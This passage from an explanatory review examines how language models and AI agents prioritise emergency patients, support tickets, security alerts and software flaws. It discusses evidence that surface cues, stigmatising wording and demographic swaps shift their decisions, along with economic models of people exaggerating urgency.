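| Distance from hospital | Lives nearby, arrived within 10 minutes of the first symptoms | Lives over an hour away, long delays on the way |
| Work | Steady office job in the daytime | Irregular night shifts in manual labour, frequent fatigue |
| Recent hospital stay | None in the past year | Discharged within the past two weeks |

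Zhang placed each sentence at the start of 220 emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, followed by the patient's age, sex, race, chief complaint, vital signs and pain score. GPT-4o-mini assigned an ESI level to each record with the positive sentence, with the negative sentence and with neither.

For three-quarters of the topics, the two sentences led to significantly different average levels. Chance would produce one or two such results in 32 tests. On some topics, both sentences moved the level in the same direction, so mentioning the topic seemed to matter more than what the sentence said about it. Zhang charts the sizes of these shifts but doesn't state them in numbers, and a shift can be statistically significant but too small to affect many patients.

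Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. Both sentences about distance give a reason to hurry, since one suggests a sudden illness and the other a long time without treatment. Any added text might also shift the level, and the experiment had no neutral sentence, such as one about the colour of the patient's coat, to test this.

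Zhang removed clinical information from the drafts by hand, but some remained. Fatigue is a symptom, a recent discharge can matter clinically, and another negative sentence describes a patient who is afraid of a violent partner. The sentences about neighbourhood income, local crime and late-night buses are better tests of a surface cue.

A label can also create a racial difference when the model ignores race. Zhang found that white patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance, and that the model treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of white patients and 40% of equally sick Black patients come by ambulance, and that mentioning it makes a patient 0.3 of a level more urgent on average. The gap between the groups is then

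(0.5 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.03 of a level.

This is small, but removing race from the record would not remove it.

### Doubt, blame and insults

Staff can also describe the same symptom with more or less respect. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, studied three kinds of stigmatising language, meaning words that discredit the patient:

- *Doubt* questions what the patient reports. A man "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10, where the neutral note says he still has 10/10 pain.
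- *Blame* attributes a problem to the patient's failings. The patient "frequently overuses oxycodone", where the neutral note says he sometimes needs more than prescribed.
- *Maligning* insults or stereotypes. The patient is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", where the neutral note says he has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioids for them.

Clinical experts wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced up to 21 phrases in each case, seven of each kind, and left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans. Huang and colleagues scored the least active plan 0, the two middle plans 50 each and the fullest plan 100. The study therefore measured treatment choices, not triage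 levels, though a model that gives less weight to a patient's pain when choosing treatment could plausibly do the same at triage.

All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. One sentence was enough for a significant change, and more sentences had a larger effect. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no laboratory test confirms it and the model must rely mostly on the patient's account. The wording affected Qwen-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the most and GLM-5.0 the least. The patient's name, age, sex and race had much smaller effects than the wording.

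Huang and colleagues say that their edits changed only the "subjective linguistic framing", but some also changed the facts. For example, "frequently" means more often than "sometimes". In one neutral note, discomfort limits the patient's movement, while the stigmatising version reports "poor effort" and omits the discomfort. Each model answered 1,920 prompts per condition, but the prompts for each condition were variations on a single patient, so the results rest on only four patients.

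The pair about the man's pain is closer to a true minimal pair, though a defender of the models could still argue that the doctor's doubt is evidence. A doctor who writes "insists" may have watched the patient walk comfortably to the toilet, or may simply distrust people who ask for opioids. The note doesn't show which is true, so a model should give the word little weight and rely on whatever the doctor observed.

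The models also rated their attitude to each patient on a questionnaire designed for clinicians, and these ratings fell for every model and condition. The drop is limited evidence of bias, because one item asks how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a model could give a worse answer simply by treating the label "noncompliant" in the patient's note as accurate.

### Patients who later got worse

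In a 2026 article in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues examined whether a label makes a model overlook a patient in danger, which the evidence above does not show. Using emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, they paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient to prioritise. With neutral clinical summaries, all three picked the higher-risk patient at a rate well above chance, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

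The researchers then added details to the records. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail, with these effects on the patient who later deteriorated:

| Added detail | Effect |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Choice moved away from this patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
| Psychiatric history | Choice moved away from this patient in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
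| Stigmatising wording instead of neutral wording | Harm greater by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harmful shift |

The first two figures are the worst results, not averages, and the effects varied a lot between models. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor had the most consistent effect, causing harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals.

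Researchers who use real outcomes don't need a panel to decide which patient was sicker, but they still need to determine whether a label is relevant. Suppose that, among patients who look equally sick, 8% of frequent visitors and 10% of other patients deteriorate. A perfect reader would then rank the frequent visitor second in a close pair, and would be wrong whenever the frequent visitor was the one who deteriorated. Any detail that lowers priority will cause some harmful changes, even if it is a fair predictor. To show that a model gives a label too much weight, researchers also need to know how often patients who really have that label deteriorate.

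The evidence on these patients gives little reason to rank them lower. Frequent users of emergency departments have worse health outcomes than other visitors, according to *Identifying Social Need Trends Among Emergency Department Super-Users*, though this describes their overall health, not their risk at a single visit. A psychiatric history can raise the risk of suicide, and a patient in a mental health crisis may be unable to describe a physical illness clearly.

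The comparison of wordings has the same problem as the one in Huang and colleagues' study. One of UT Southwestern's examples contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These are different medical situations, so tone alone may not explain the extra harm. But someone who injected heroin today is at risk of an overdose or a serious infection, which should move the patient up the queue.

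### The same words and clinicians

Clinicians make similar errors. In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, emergency staff in Jerusalem described leaving psychiatric patients to wait at triage. One nurse compared those who come often to the boy who cried wolf. The nurse said staff push them aside and then discover that this time they are truly sick.

Huang and colleagues also cite two controlled experiments, by Goddu and colleagues in 2018 and Sheth and colleagues in 2025, as evidence that clinicians treat patients less actively after reading stigmatising notes. Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha helped to run both the 2018 experiment and the test of the nine models. The effect is in the same direction in people and models, but no clinicians answered the models' questions about the same 21 phrases, so the claim by Huang and colleagues that models "exacerbate"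 human bias goes further than this evidence.

Explicitly stigmatising terms are uncommon overall but more frequent in the notes of certain groups. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* covers 851,130 patients seen in one year. Such terms appeared in the notes of 3.1% of all patients but 15.9% of those who had been homeless. Only 0.9% of emergency notes contained one, so the results for a single sentence are more relevant to a working hospital than those for notes with 14 or 21 stigmatising phrases, which are extreme cases.

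### Changing only sex or race

Sex and race are easier to test cleanly because a program can swap them without rewriting the patient's history. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) changed the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess and asked five models for an ESI level. They left out pregnancies and other cases tied to one sex. The share of pairs in which the level changed ranged from 9.9% (GPT-4.1-Nano) to 43.8% (Nemotron-3-Super). Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs but in about 0.4% of cases when it was given the same record twice, so randomness explains very little of its result.

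Counting how often the level changes is a poor way to measure discrimination, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. When Gemini's two answers differed, the woman received the less urgent level 1.34 times as often as the man. For Nemotron, the ratio was 0.92, which slightly favoured women.

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues trained a model, Mistral NeMo 12B, to reproduce triage decisions recorded at Bordeaux University Hospital, which allows a comparison with nurses. They then swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 records. They repeated this with American records from MIMIC-IV, the database that includes Beth Israel Deaconess patients. The next table gives the results of both studies as percentages of pairs. The middle columns are calculated from the published totals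 and ratios or differences.

| Model | Level changed | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 against women |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 1.8 against men |
| Trained on Bordeaux decisions | 8.4 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 against women |
| Trained on American decisions | 28.2 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 2.2 against women |

Nemotron's main problem is instability. It gave a different urgency level to more than two patients in five when their gender and name changed, but showed hardly any overall preference for either gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest preference in Young and Matthews' test, rating the woman less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse. It changed its answer in at least 9.9% of pairs, so the rates of these two outcomes differed by at least 3.6 percentage points. Yet its urgency levels corresponded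 to hospital admission almost equally well for men and women, so a hospital that checked only this correspondence would have missed the bias.

The cause also differed between models. When Young and Matthews changed the stated gender but kept the name, DeepSeek still favoured men, by 1.57 to 1, while Gemini's preference disappeared.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues call the effects they found small and do not claim that these harmed patients. The average difference in Bordeaux was about 0.01 of a triage level. Their model learned from what nurses recorded, so it could also have learned differences that were clinically justified. In one check, they changed only the gendered words in the notes, and the model rated patients as more urgent on balance, by 10 to 12 points, whether the swap was from male to female or the reverse. This bears on Zhang's result too, because an edit can evidently shift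 a model's answer in one direction regardless of what the edit says about the patient.

Several tests, including the test of ChatGPT Health, have found no effect of sex or race. Small samples may explain some of these results. If a model changes its answer in a share *d* of *n* independent pairs, the standard error of the difference between the two directions is about √(*d*/*n*). With *d* = 0.117, the share for Gemini, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for 190 patients and 0.35 for 9,346. A real difference of 1.7 points would go undetected in the smaller sample but be obvious in the larger one.

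*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used the smaller sample. It gave each patient 12 combinations of sex and race and tested seven models, all now old. Three models gave women significantly more urgent levels than men, the reverse of the Bordeaux result. Race had a significant effect in five models. For the same symptoms, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a gap of two-thirds of a level. The other two models, o3-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, showed no significant effect of sex, race or the combination. The sample was large enough to rule out a gap the size of GPT-4o-mini's in those two models, but not a much smaller one.

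Lee, Shang and colleagues also write that white men were the least preferred group "across all models". Their results show this for only three of the seven models, and in one of those three, white men tied with Asian men. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for known disparities, but nobody has tested this. They assume that triage should not depend on sex or race because the ESI rules mention neither, though they accept that sex in particular can be clinically relevant.

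Other tests of race point to small effects on urgency. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "White" or "Black" to 45 vignettes, which did not affect the model's performance, according to Lee, Shang and colleagues. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 500 emergency cases with 23 different patient identities. Only two models changed their triage answers significantly for any group, by about 3% in each. In the pooled results, the models rated Black, homeless and transgender patients as urgent more often, by less than two percentage points.

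The same labels had much larger effects on recommendations for a mental health assessment. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one when the case described the patient as homeless than when it gave no identity. Some increase may be reasonable, because homelessness is associated with psychiatric illness. But the symptoms were identical, and once the recommendation is in the record, it becomes another label for the next reader.

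## Service desks, cloud incidents and software vulnerabilities

An emergency record usually includes vital signs, so a model can check the patient's description against them. Support tickets rarely include comparable measurements. The customer reports that something is broken, but the number of failed servers and of people who depend on them is recorded in other systems that the model may not have access to. There is also less research than in medicine. Most studies measure how often models agree with past staff decisions, and very few test whether changing a ticket's wording changes the model's decision.

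### How TickIt decides what to escalate

The most detailed account of a working system comes from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that follows support conversations on the company's cloud platform, Volcano Engine. Between August and December 2024, the program processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them.

A ticket opens a chat between the customer and a support analyst. Important details often emerge only during the chat, so TickIt repeats its analysis as the conversation continues:

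1. A language model reads the conversation and chooses a category, such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss. The prompt asks it to reason before answering and includes a few solved examples. If no category fits, the model answers "Others" and the ticket stays with the analyst.
2. If a category does fit, the model summarises the problem and names the cloud product if it can. TickIt converts the summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of tickets it has already escalated. The measure is cosine similarity, **v·w** / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Above a threshold of 0.88, TickIt treats the ticket as a duplicate and links it to the earlier one.
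3. If the problem is new, TickIt alerts the responsible team. System failures go to on-call engineers and angry complaints to customer managers.
4. The team can approve or reject the alert with a button. These votes become training labels, and joining the chat from the alert counts as approval.

A rejected alert shows that the category was wrong but not how the model should have reasoned. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model the right category and had it write the reasoning that leads to it. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on these examples and the approved ones.

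This design makes tone relevant for one team and a surface cue for another. A customer who is furious about a trivial fault may need a call from a customer manager, but the on-call engineer should not be alerted. The published scores do not measure whether TickIt makes this distinction. They count any category except "Others" as an escalation, so an angry complaint wrongly sent to the engineer would count as correct.

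### What the precision and recall figures measure

*Precision* is the share of escalated tickets that deserved escalation, and *recall* is the share of deserving tickets that the system escalated. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on 160 tickets from November and December 2024:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with a small neural network | 75.3% | 85.6% | 80.1% |
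| Language model with a prompt | 81.7% | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| The same, with similar past tickets in the prompt | 81.0% | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 81.8% | 91.2% | 86.2% |

Fine-tuning raised recall from 82.1% to 91.2% at almost the same precision. However, the test included only tickets that TickIt had escalated and staff had then rated. The old and new versions ran side by side in those two months, and either could trigger an escalation. A serious ticket that both versions missed could not enter the test, so the share of all serious tickets that TickIt catches is unknown.

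The fine-tuned model's precision may also be little better than escalating every ticket would give. Across all five months, staff approved about 81% of the escalations they rated. If the test tickets had the same share, about 130 of the 160 deserved escalation and 30 did not. The published figures would then mean that the model escalated about 119 of the 130, but also about 26 of the 30. Escalating all 160 would have given a precision of 81%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 90%, which is better than the F1 score of any method in the table.

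TickIt's main job is to pick out one ticket in ten from the whole stream, and the approval rate suggests that it does this reasonably well. But the comparison provides little evidence about how well it separates serious tickets from those that only sound serious. Liu and colleagues also report that tickets escalated by TickIt took 39% less time to resolve than tickets escalated by hand, but tickets were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

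### Exaggerated, bland and ambiguous tickets

Liu and colleagues, who had watched TickIt at work for months, reviewed its mistakes and noticed that customers' personal styles affected it. TickIt could escalate a ticket needlessly when a customer exaggerated a problem's impact, and it could miss a serious fault when the customer described it blandly. These are the same two errors as in the calm and alarmed tickets at the start.

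The TickIt researchers give no counts and did not rewrite any tickets. They describe their review as covering wrong escalations, which would include exaggerated tickets but not the bland ones that TickIt never flagged. The claim about bland tickets is therefore plausible but has less support.

In their other example, which is unrelated to style, a customer writes, "Multiple instances have encountered errors." If the instances are GPU servers, which other companies rent to run their AI systems, the errors could be a critical failure of basic infrastructure. If they are offline jobs in Spark, a tool for processing large batches of data, the message often means only that a job has failed and retried several times.

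Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the tickets containing this sentence concern GPU servers and 70% concern Spark jobs, and that 90% of the GPU tickets and 5% of the Spark tickets are critical. A model that does not know the product can only estimate

P(critical) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.31.

If the model escalates every such ticket, about 69% of the alarms are false, and if it escalates none, it misses every critical failure. Given the product, the probability of a critical failure is 0.9 or 0.05, and the decision is easy. Adding "this is a disaster!" would not reveal which product had failed, but a model with so little other information could easily respond to it, as the regression in the first section predicts.

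As a remedy, Liu and colleagues have the model name the product in its summary, which it writes after deciding that the ticket belongs in an escalation category. Naming the product there helps the engineer who receives the alert and improves the search for duplicates, but it comes too late to prevent a wrong escalation.

The number of affected users is also often missing, because a customer usually knows only about their own failure. TickIt recovers some of this information through its duplicate check, since many customers reporting one fault suggests a wide outage. In the labelled data, 14.7% of the escalated tickets were duplicates. Monitoring data can show the scale directly. If a dashboard shows 3,000 machines down instead of three, the priority should change even though the customer's message stays the same. Even a model that ignores tone has to guess the scale if it receives only that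 message.

### Learning from past priorities

An organisation can train a model on its old tickets instead of using a general chatbot. In December 2025, Lê and Ait Bachir compared two ways of doing this on the IT tickets described earlier. The cheaper way uses a ready-made embedding model to turn each ticket into 768 numbers, then groups or classifies the tickets by those numbers. The other uses their own fine-tuned model.

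The best of the 30 embedding pipelines tested had a test F1 score of 52% for urgency and 43% for impact, against 70% and 87% for the fine-tuned model. Grouping similar tickets worked badly, perhaps because tickets about the same subject can have very different priorities. Some of the classifiers almost memorised the training tickets, scoring near 100% on them, but did much worse on new ones.

The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because only that model received the time from submission to deadline, which at some desks would nearly reveal the priority. Lê and Ait Bachir did not test the model without this input, so some of the improvement may come from the deadline and not from a better reading of the text. They also converted every ticket to lower case before training, so their model could not use capital letters as a cue, although it could still learn from the word "urgent".

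The sender's identity can also predict priority. *ESSMArT Way to Manage User Requests* (2018) reports that the customer's organisation and brand name were important predictors of ticket priority in *ESSMArT*, an older system for handling software users' requests. As with VIP requests, whether this is a shortcut depends on the desk's policy.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, tested general models with prompts instead. They mainly studied how to choose the best setup with few human checks, using ticket priority as one of their tasks. The models read a ticket's subject and text and chose one of five levels, from critical to very low. The levels assigned by support agents served as the correct answers. GPT-5-nano with a short prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a prompt for a detailed analysis, and GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning all scored about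 0.85.

That sounds like 85% accuracy, but the score gives 0.8 points for an answer one level off, 0.5 for two levels and 0.2 for three. If all the errors were one level off, a model could score 0.85 by getting the exact level right only 25% of the time:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

A model that always answered "medium" could do just as well. It would score 0.87 if the tickets were split equally among high, medium and low. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models judged severity well, and it does not show which features of the tickets they relied on.

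Past priorities are also an uncertain standard. *Bug Priority Change Prediction* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers and managers set and revise bug priorities largely by subjective judgement. It quotes a developer on one Apache project who was unsure about a change while making it. It also cites a study of Apache projects in which about 8% of bugs later changed priority, usually by one level. The 8% is not an error rate, since new facts can justify a change and many wrong labels may never be reviewed. Alarmed wording may also have influenced the labels, as it may have influenced the clinicians' replies to Reddit posts.

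### Capital letters, anger and the word "urgent"

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether wording misleads models at real service desks, by adding "urgent" or a job title to half of a set of real tickets and comparing the priorities the models assign. The evidence that it does is therefore observational and comes mainly from ByteDance's error review.

The closest controlled test uses artificial tickets. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, studied models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The main ones were Jev, a commercial model, and Kev, an open family in three sizes. A program built each ticket from a template, and the correct priority followed from a rule stated in the prompt:

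priority = urgency of the issue (0, 1 or 2) + 1 if the customer is angry + 1 for a gold or enterprise customer, up to a maximum of 4.

In one example, an enterprise customer asks for a new email address on an account that still works, and adds, "I want this escalated NOW." The request, the anger and the enterprise account score 1 point each, so the correct priority is 3. The same request would be at the bottom of the impact and urgency grid in the first section. Under the *TypedBench* rule, anger is not a surface cue, because the policy adds a point for it.

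Capital letters are not part of the rule. The researchers put 200 whole tickets into capitals, including the line about the customer's account. Jev's accuracy on priority fell by 6.0 percentage points (12 tickets), and that of the largest Kev model fell by 5.5 (11 tickets). If those 12 were the only answers that changed, the standard error would be about √(0.06 / 200), or 1.7 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, these were the largest drops among six kinds of edit and several questions, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate an effect.

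Sharma and colleagues do not report whether the capitals raised or lowered the priorities. The models may have treated them as a sign of anger and added a point for it. The smallest Kev model did lose 11 points on judging whether the customer was angry. But capitals can also make text harder for a model to process. Laya, an older type of model, lost 30.5 points on choosing the right department, where anger should be irrelevant. The experiment shows that capitals can change a ticket's priority, but not that models treat them as a sign of urgency.

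Other results were more reassuring. Irrelevant remarks, such as a postscript about an old delivery problem with another company, changed Jev's accuracy by at most half a point. Jev also ranked complaints correctly on all four of the researchers' severity scales. One scale ran from a typo in a settings menu to a whole team locked out two hours before payroll.

The operator's wording of the priority rule mattered more than the customer's use of capitals. Jev's accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% when the researchers reworded the rule without changing its meaning. All its mistakes were off by one priority level, and it tended to overrate routine requests from customers who were neither blocked nor at risk of losing money. When the researchers deleted the customer's account type, two priorities fitted equally well, but Jev still gave its first choice an average probability of 0.89. A desk that sends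 only low-confidence tickets to a person would probably miss such cases.

Some developers already try to separate emotion from urgency. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, uses a prompt for labelling customer conversations that includes the line "high emotion does not automatically imply high urgency". But the same prompt has the model judge urgency from the user's expression, so a calm customer with a serious problem could still get a low score.

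### Alerts and searches that find nothing

In a security team, the first message usually comes from detection software instead of a customer. The software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and an analyst decides whether to dismiss or escalate it. Most alerts are harmless. An alert contains little information, so an AI agent has to search the system's records before deciding.

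In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. They tested five agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

The agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when their searches returned no records. The table gives the share of attack alerts that three of the designs dismissed:

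| Agent design | No search found records | At least one search found records |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then one answer | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| Each result guides the next search | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| The agent reviews its own decision | 96.2% | 37.6% |

An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Treating it as a sign of safety works like a shortcut, usually giving the right answer because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, agents that found no records correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attacks. Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals and 18.0% of all alerts, so dismissing an alert after an empty search was no safer than dismissing one at random.

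This is still an association, because nobody changed the search results while keeping the alert the same. Attacks that leave fewer traces may be harder to recognise in any case. Asking the agents to check their own work corrected 16 decisions and spoiled 79 in one design, and corrected 25 and spoiled 132 in another.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier designs did. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

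The improvement is large, but a simple shortcut would also do well on this test. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would miss only 2.2% of the attacks and raise no false alarms, without searching the records. The agents were not given this information, but the researchers had designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts. An agent that just escalated web-server errors more often would achieve most of the improvement. On a network where such errors are usually harmless, it would raise many false alarms, so AIDA needs to be tested on different attacks.

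There is even less evidence for cloud incidents, such as a failed data centre. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 incidents from Microsoft Azure, Google, GitHub and Atlassian, each with a recorded severity, but it tests whether models can find the cause and propose a fix. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with several people at once, includes an incident whose severity follows from a fixed rule. The incident is surrounded by talk of burnout, false positives and audit noise, which should not affect the rating. Having models rate the incident with and without that talk would directly test whether surface cues influence them.

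### Software flaws and the direction of errors

Security teams also have to decide which flaws in their software to fix first. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, tested this in October 2025 on 384 publicly catalogued flaws. They used a scheme called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which asks four questions:

- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
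- Can they automate the attack?
- How much technical damage would it do?
- How badly would it affect the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing?

A decision tree turns the answers into one of four actions: *Track*, *Track\** (monitor more closely), *Attend* or *Act*. The models answered the questions and a program applied the tree. Testing four models with 12 prompt styles, three kinds of organisation and three repetitions took 165,888 queries.

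All four models set the priority too high more often than too low. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 set it too high more often than they got it right. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, with about 22,200 correct outcomes and 11,900 that were too high, but it also set the priority too low more often than the others did. All four models are now old, and three of them were cheap, small versions even at the time.

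Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the models may be risk-averse or may have seen too many severe flaws in training. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern could be that most of the flaws belonged at *Track*, the lowest level, where any mistake is too high. If, for example, 70% of flaws belonged at *Track*, 15% at *Track\**, 10% at *Attend* and 5% at *Act*, a model choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, too high 62.5% of the time and too low 12.5% of the time. For a high-risk organisation, the models' agreement with the reference answers was close to chance, with an unweighted kappa of 0.06 to 0.10. The models may therefore have over-prioritised partly because they were inaccurate, without any special sensitivity to alarming descriptions.

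The models did best at judging whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw, with an F1 score of up to 0.79. Public databases often state this explicitly. The models did worst at judging the effect on the organisation's mission and people's wellbeing, where no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.43. The same flaw, with the same published description, could endanger lives at a power plant but might only interrupt bookings at a leisure centre. The prompt said whether the organisation was a power plant, a supermarket or a leisure centre, but real security teams know far more about what each computer does. The public data also had no reference answers for this question, so the researchers had to supply their own.

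## People who write "urgent" to be served first

Some people try to move up the queue, unlike most of the patients and customers described so far. Writing "urgent" takes a second and puts the writer ahead of others, who then wait longer. A triage system that rewards the word gives people a reason to use it, and as more of them do, it becomes less useful for identifying urgent cases.

### How the word loses its meaning

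Suppose 5 of 100 tickets are critical, and 60% of the people with critical problems write "urgent". The table compares two desks. At the first, 20% of the other customers also write "urgent", and at the second, 60% do. Both desks answer all the tickets marked "urgent" first, in random order, and then the rest.

| | 20% of others write "urgent" | 60% of others write "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Marked tickets | 22 | 60 |
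| Critical tickets among the marked | 3 (13.6%) | 3 (5%) |
| Critical tickets among the unmarked | 2 of 78 (2.6%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Average place of a marked ticket | 11.5 | 30.5 |
| Average place of an unmarked ticket | 61.5 | 80.5 |

At the first desk, a ticket marked "urgent" is about five times as likely to be critical as an unmarked one, and the five critical tickets have an average place of 31.5, compared with 50.5 in random order. At the second desk, marked tickets are no more likely to be critical than unmarked ones, and the average place of the critical tickets is 50.5 again. The two customers there who described a critical problem without writing "urgent" fare much worse, with an average place of 80.5.

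Overuse of "urgent" does not stop by itself, because the benefit of writing it stays the same however many others do. If *m* of the other 99 customers write "urgent", a customer who does not write it has an average place of (*m* + 101) / 2, and one who does has an average place of (*m* + 2) / 2. The difference is 49.5 places whatever *m* is. If all 100 write it, everyone has the same average place as if nobody had.

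### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows a fact that the receiver does not, such as how serious a fault is. The receiver reads the message, allowing for what the sender wants, and takes an action that affects them both. They proved that the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the fact lies. They also showed that, in one sense, messages become more informative as the two parties' interests become more alike.

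A simple case shows how coarse the messages can get. Let severity be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The desk wants to give each ticket a priority equal to its severity, every customer wants *b* more than that, and both dislike errors in proportion to their square. Customers write "routine" below some severity *x* and "urgent" above it. The desk then gives routine tickets a priority of *x*/2 and urgent ones (1 + *x*)/2, the averages of the two ranges. A customer exactly at *x* has to be equally happy with either, so the priority that customer wants must lie halfway between them:

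*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*) / 4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the switch comes at 0.3, so 70% of customers write "urgent". With *b* = 0.25, all of them do. Five honest levels require *b* to be below 0.025, so a desk that lets customers choose among five priorities will probably get less detail than it asks for.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes two extreme cases. The sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing useful, which is called *babbling*. Babbling also occurs when customers want top priority whatever the fault, because they would put any word that brought faster service in every ticket.

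At real desks, the word "urgent" usually still carries some information, presumably because many people dislike lying or haven't noticed that it gets them served sooner. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to claims that the receiver can verify. Most defences against exaggerated urgency are meant to make claims easier to verify.

### Strategic classification

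*Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) models a decision-maker who announces a rule and people who then alter their features to get a favourable decision. These changes take effort or money and do not change the truth about a person's case. The decision-maker knows how much effort or money they take and can anticipate them when choosing the rule.

Hardt and colleagues showed how to get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule for a natural class of costs, even when the decision-maker has only examples to learn from. For costs in general, even approximating the best result is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) says that the best rule for the natural class is always a cutoff, and calls the assumption about costs strong and somewhat unrealistic.

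Suppose a model scores how serious each description looks, from 0 to 10, and staff want to give fast service to cases that would score 5 or more if described honestly. Fast service is worth 2 units of effort to everybody, and each point of exaggeration takes 1 unit, so writers will exaggerate by up to 2 points. A cutoff of 5 therefore lets in everyone with an honest score of 3 or more. A cutoff of 7 lets in exactly the right people, but only if those with honest scores between 5 and 7 exaggerate, so someone with an honest 6 who simply reports the facts doesn't get fast service.

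The cutoff is even harder on people who struggle to write persuasively. If adding a point takes 2 units of effort for a customer writing in a second language, that customer can add only 1 point, and a ticket with an honest score of 5.5 still falls short of the cutoff. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves more generally that making a rule harder to game also widens the gap between the effort disadvantaged and advantaged groups need to satisfy it.

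The word "urgent" costs nothing to add, so no cutoff based on it can work for long.

### When people learn, or have an AI write for them

Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people try to improve their outcome even when they cannot see the rule. A customer who files a ticket every week can also learn which phrases get a quick reply.

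The desk can learn as well. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a decision-maker who revises the rule after each person without knowing anyone's true features or how hard those features are to misrepresent. It compares the decision-maker's average loss with that of the best fixed rule, taking into account that people would have behaved differently under that rule. Service desks have the same problem when they test a new model on old tickets, because customers wrote those tickets for the old system. Retraining on recent tickets helps only if the labels record what engineers eventually found. If they record the priority each ticket received on arrival, the model learns to reproduce priorities that customers inflated.

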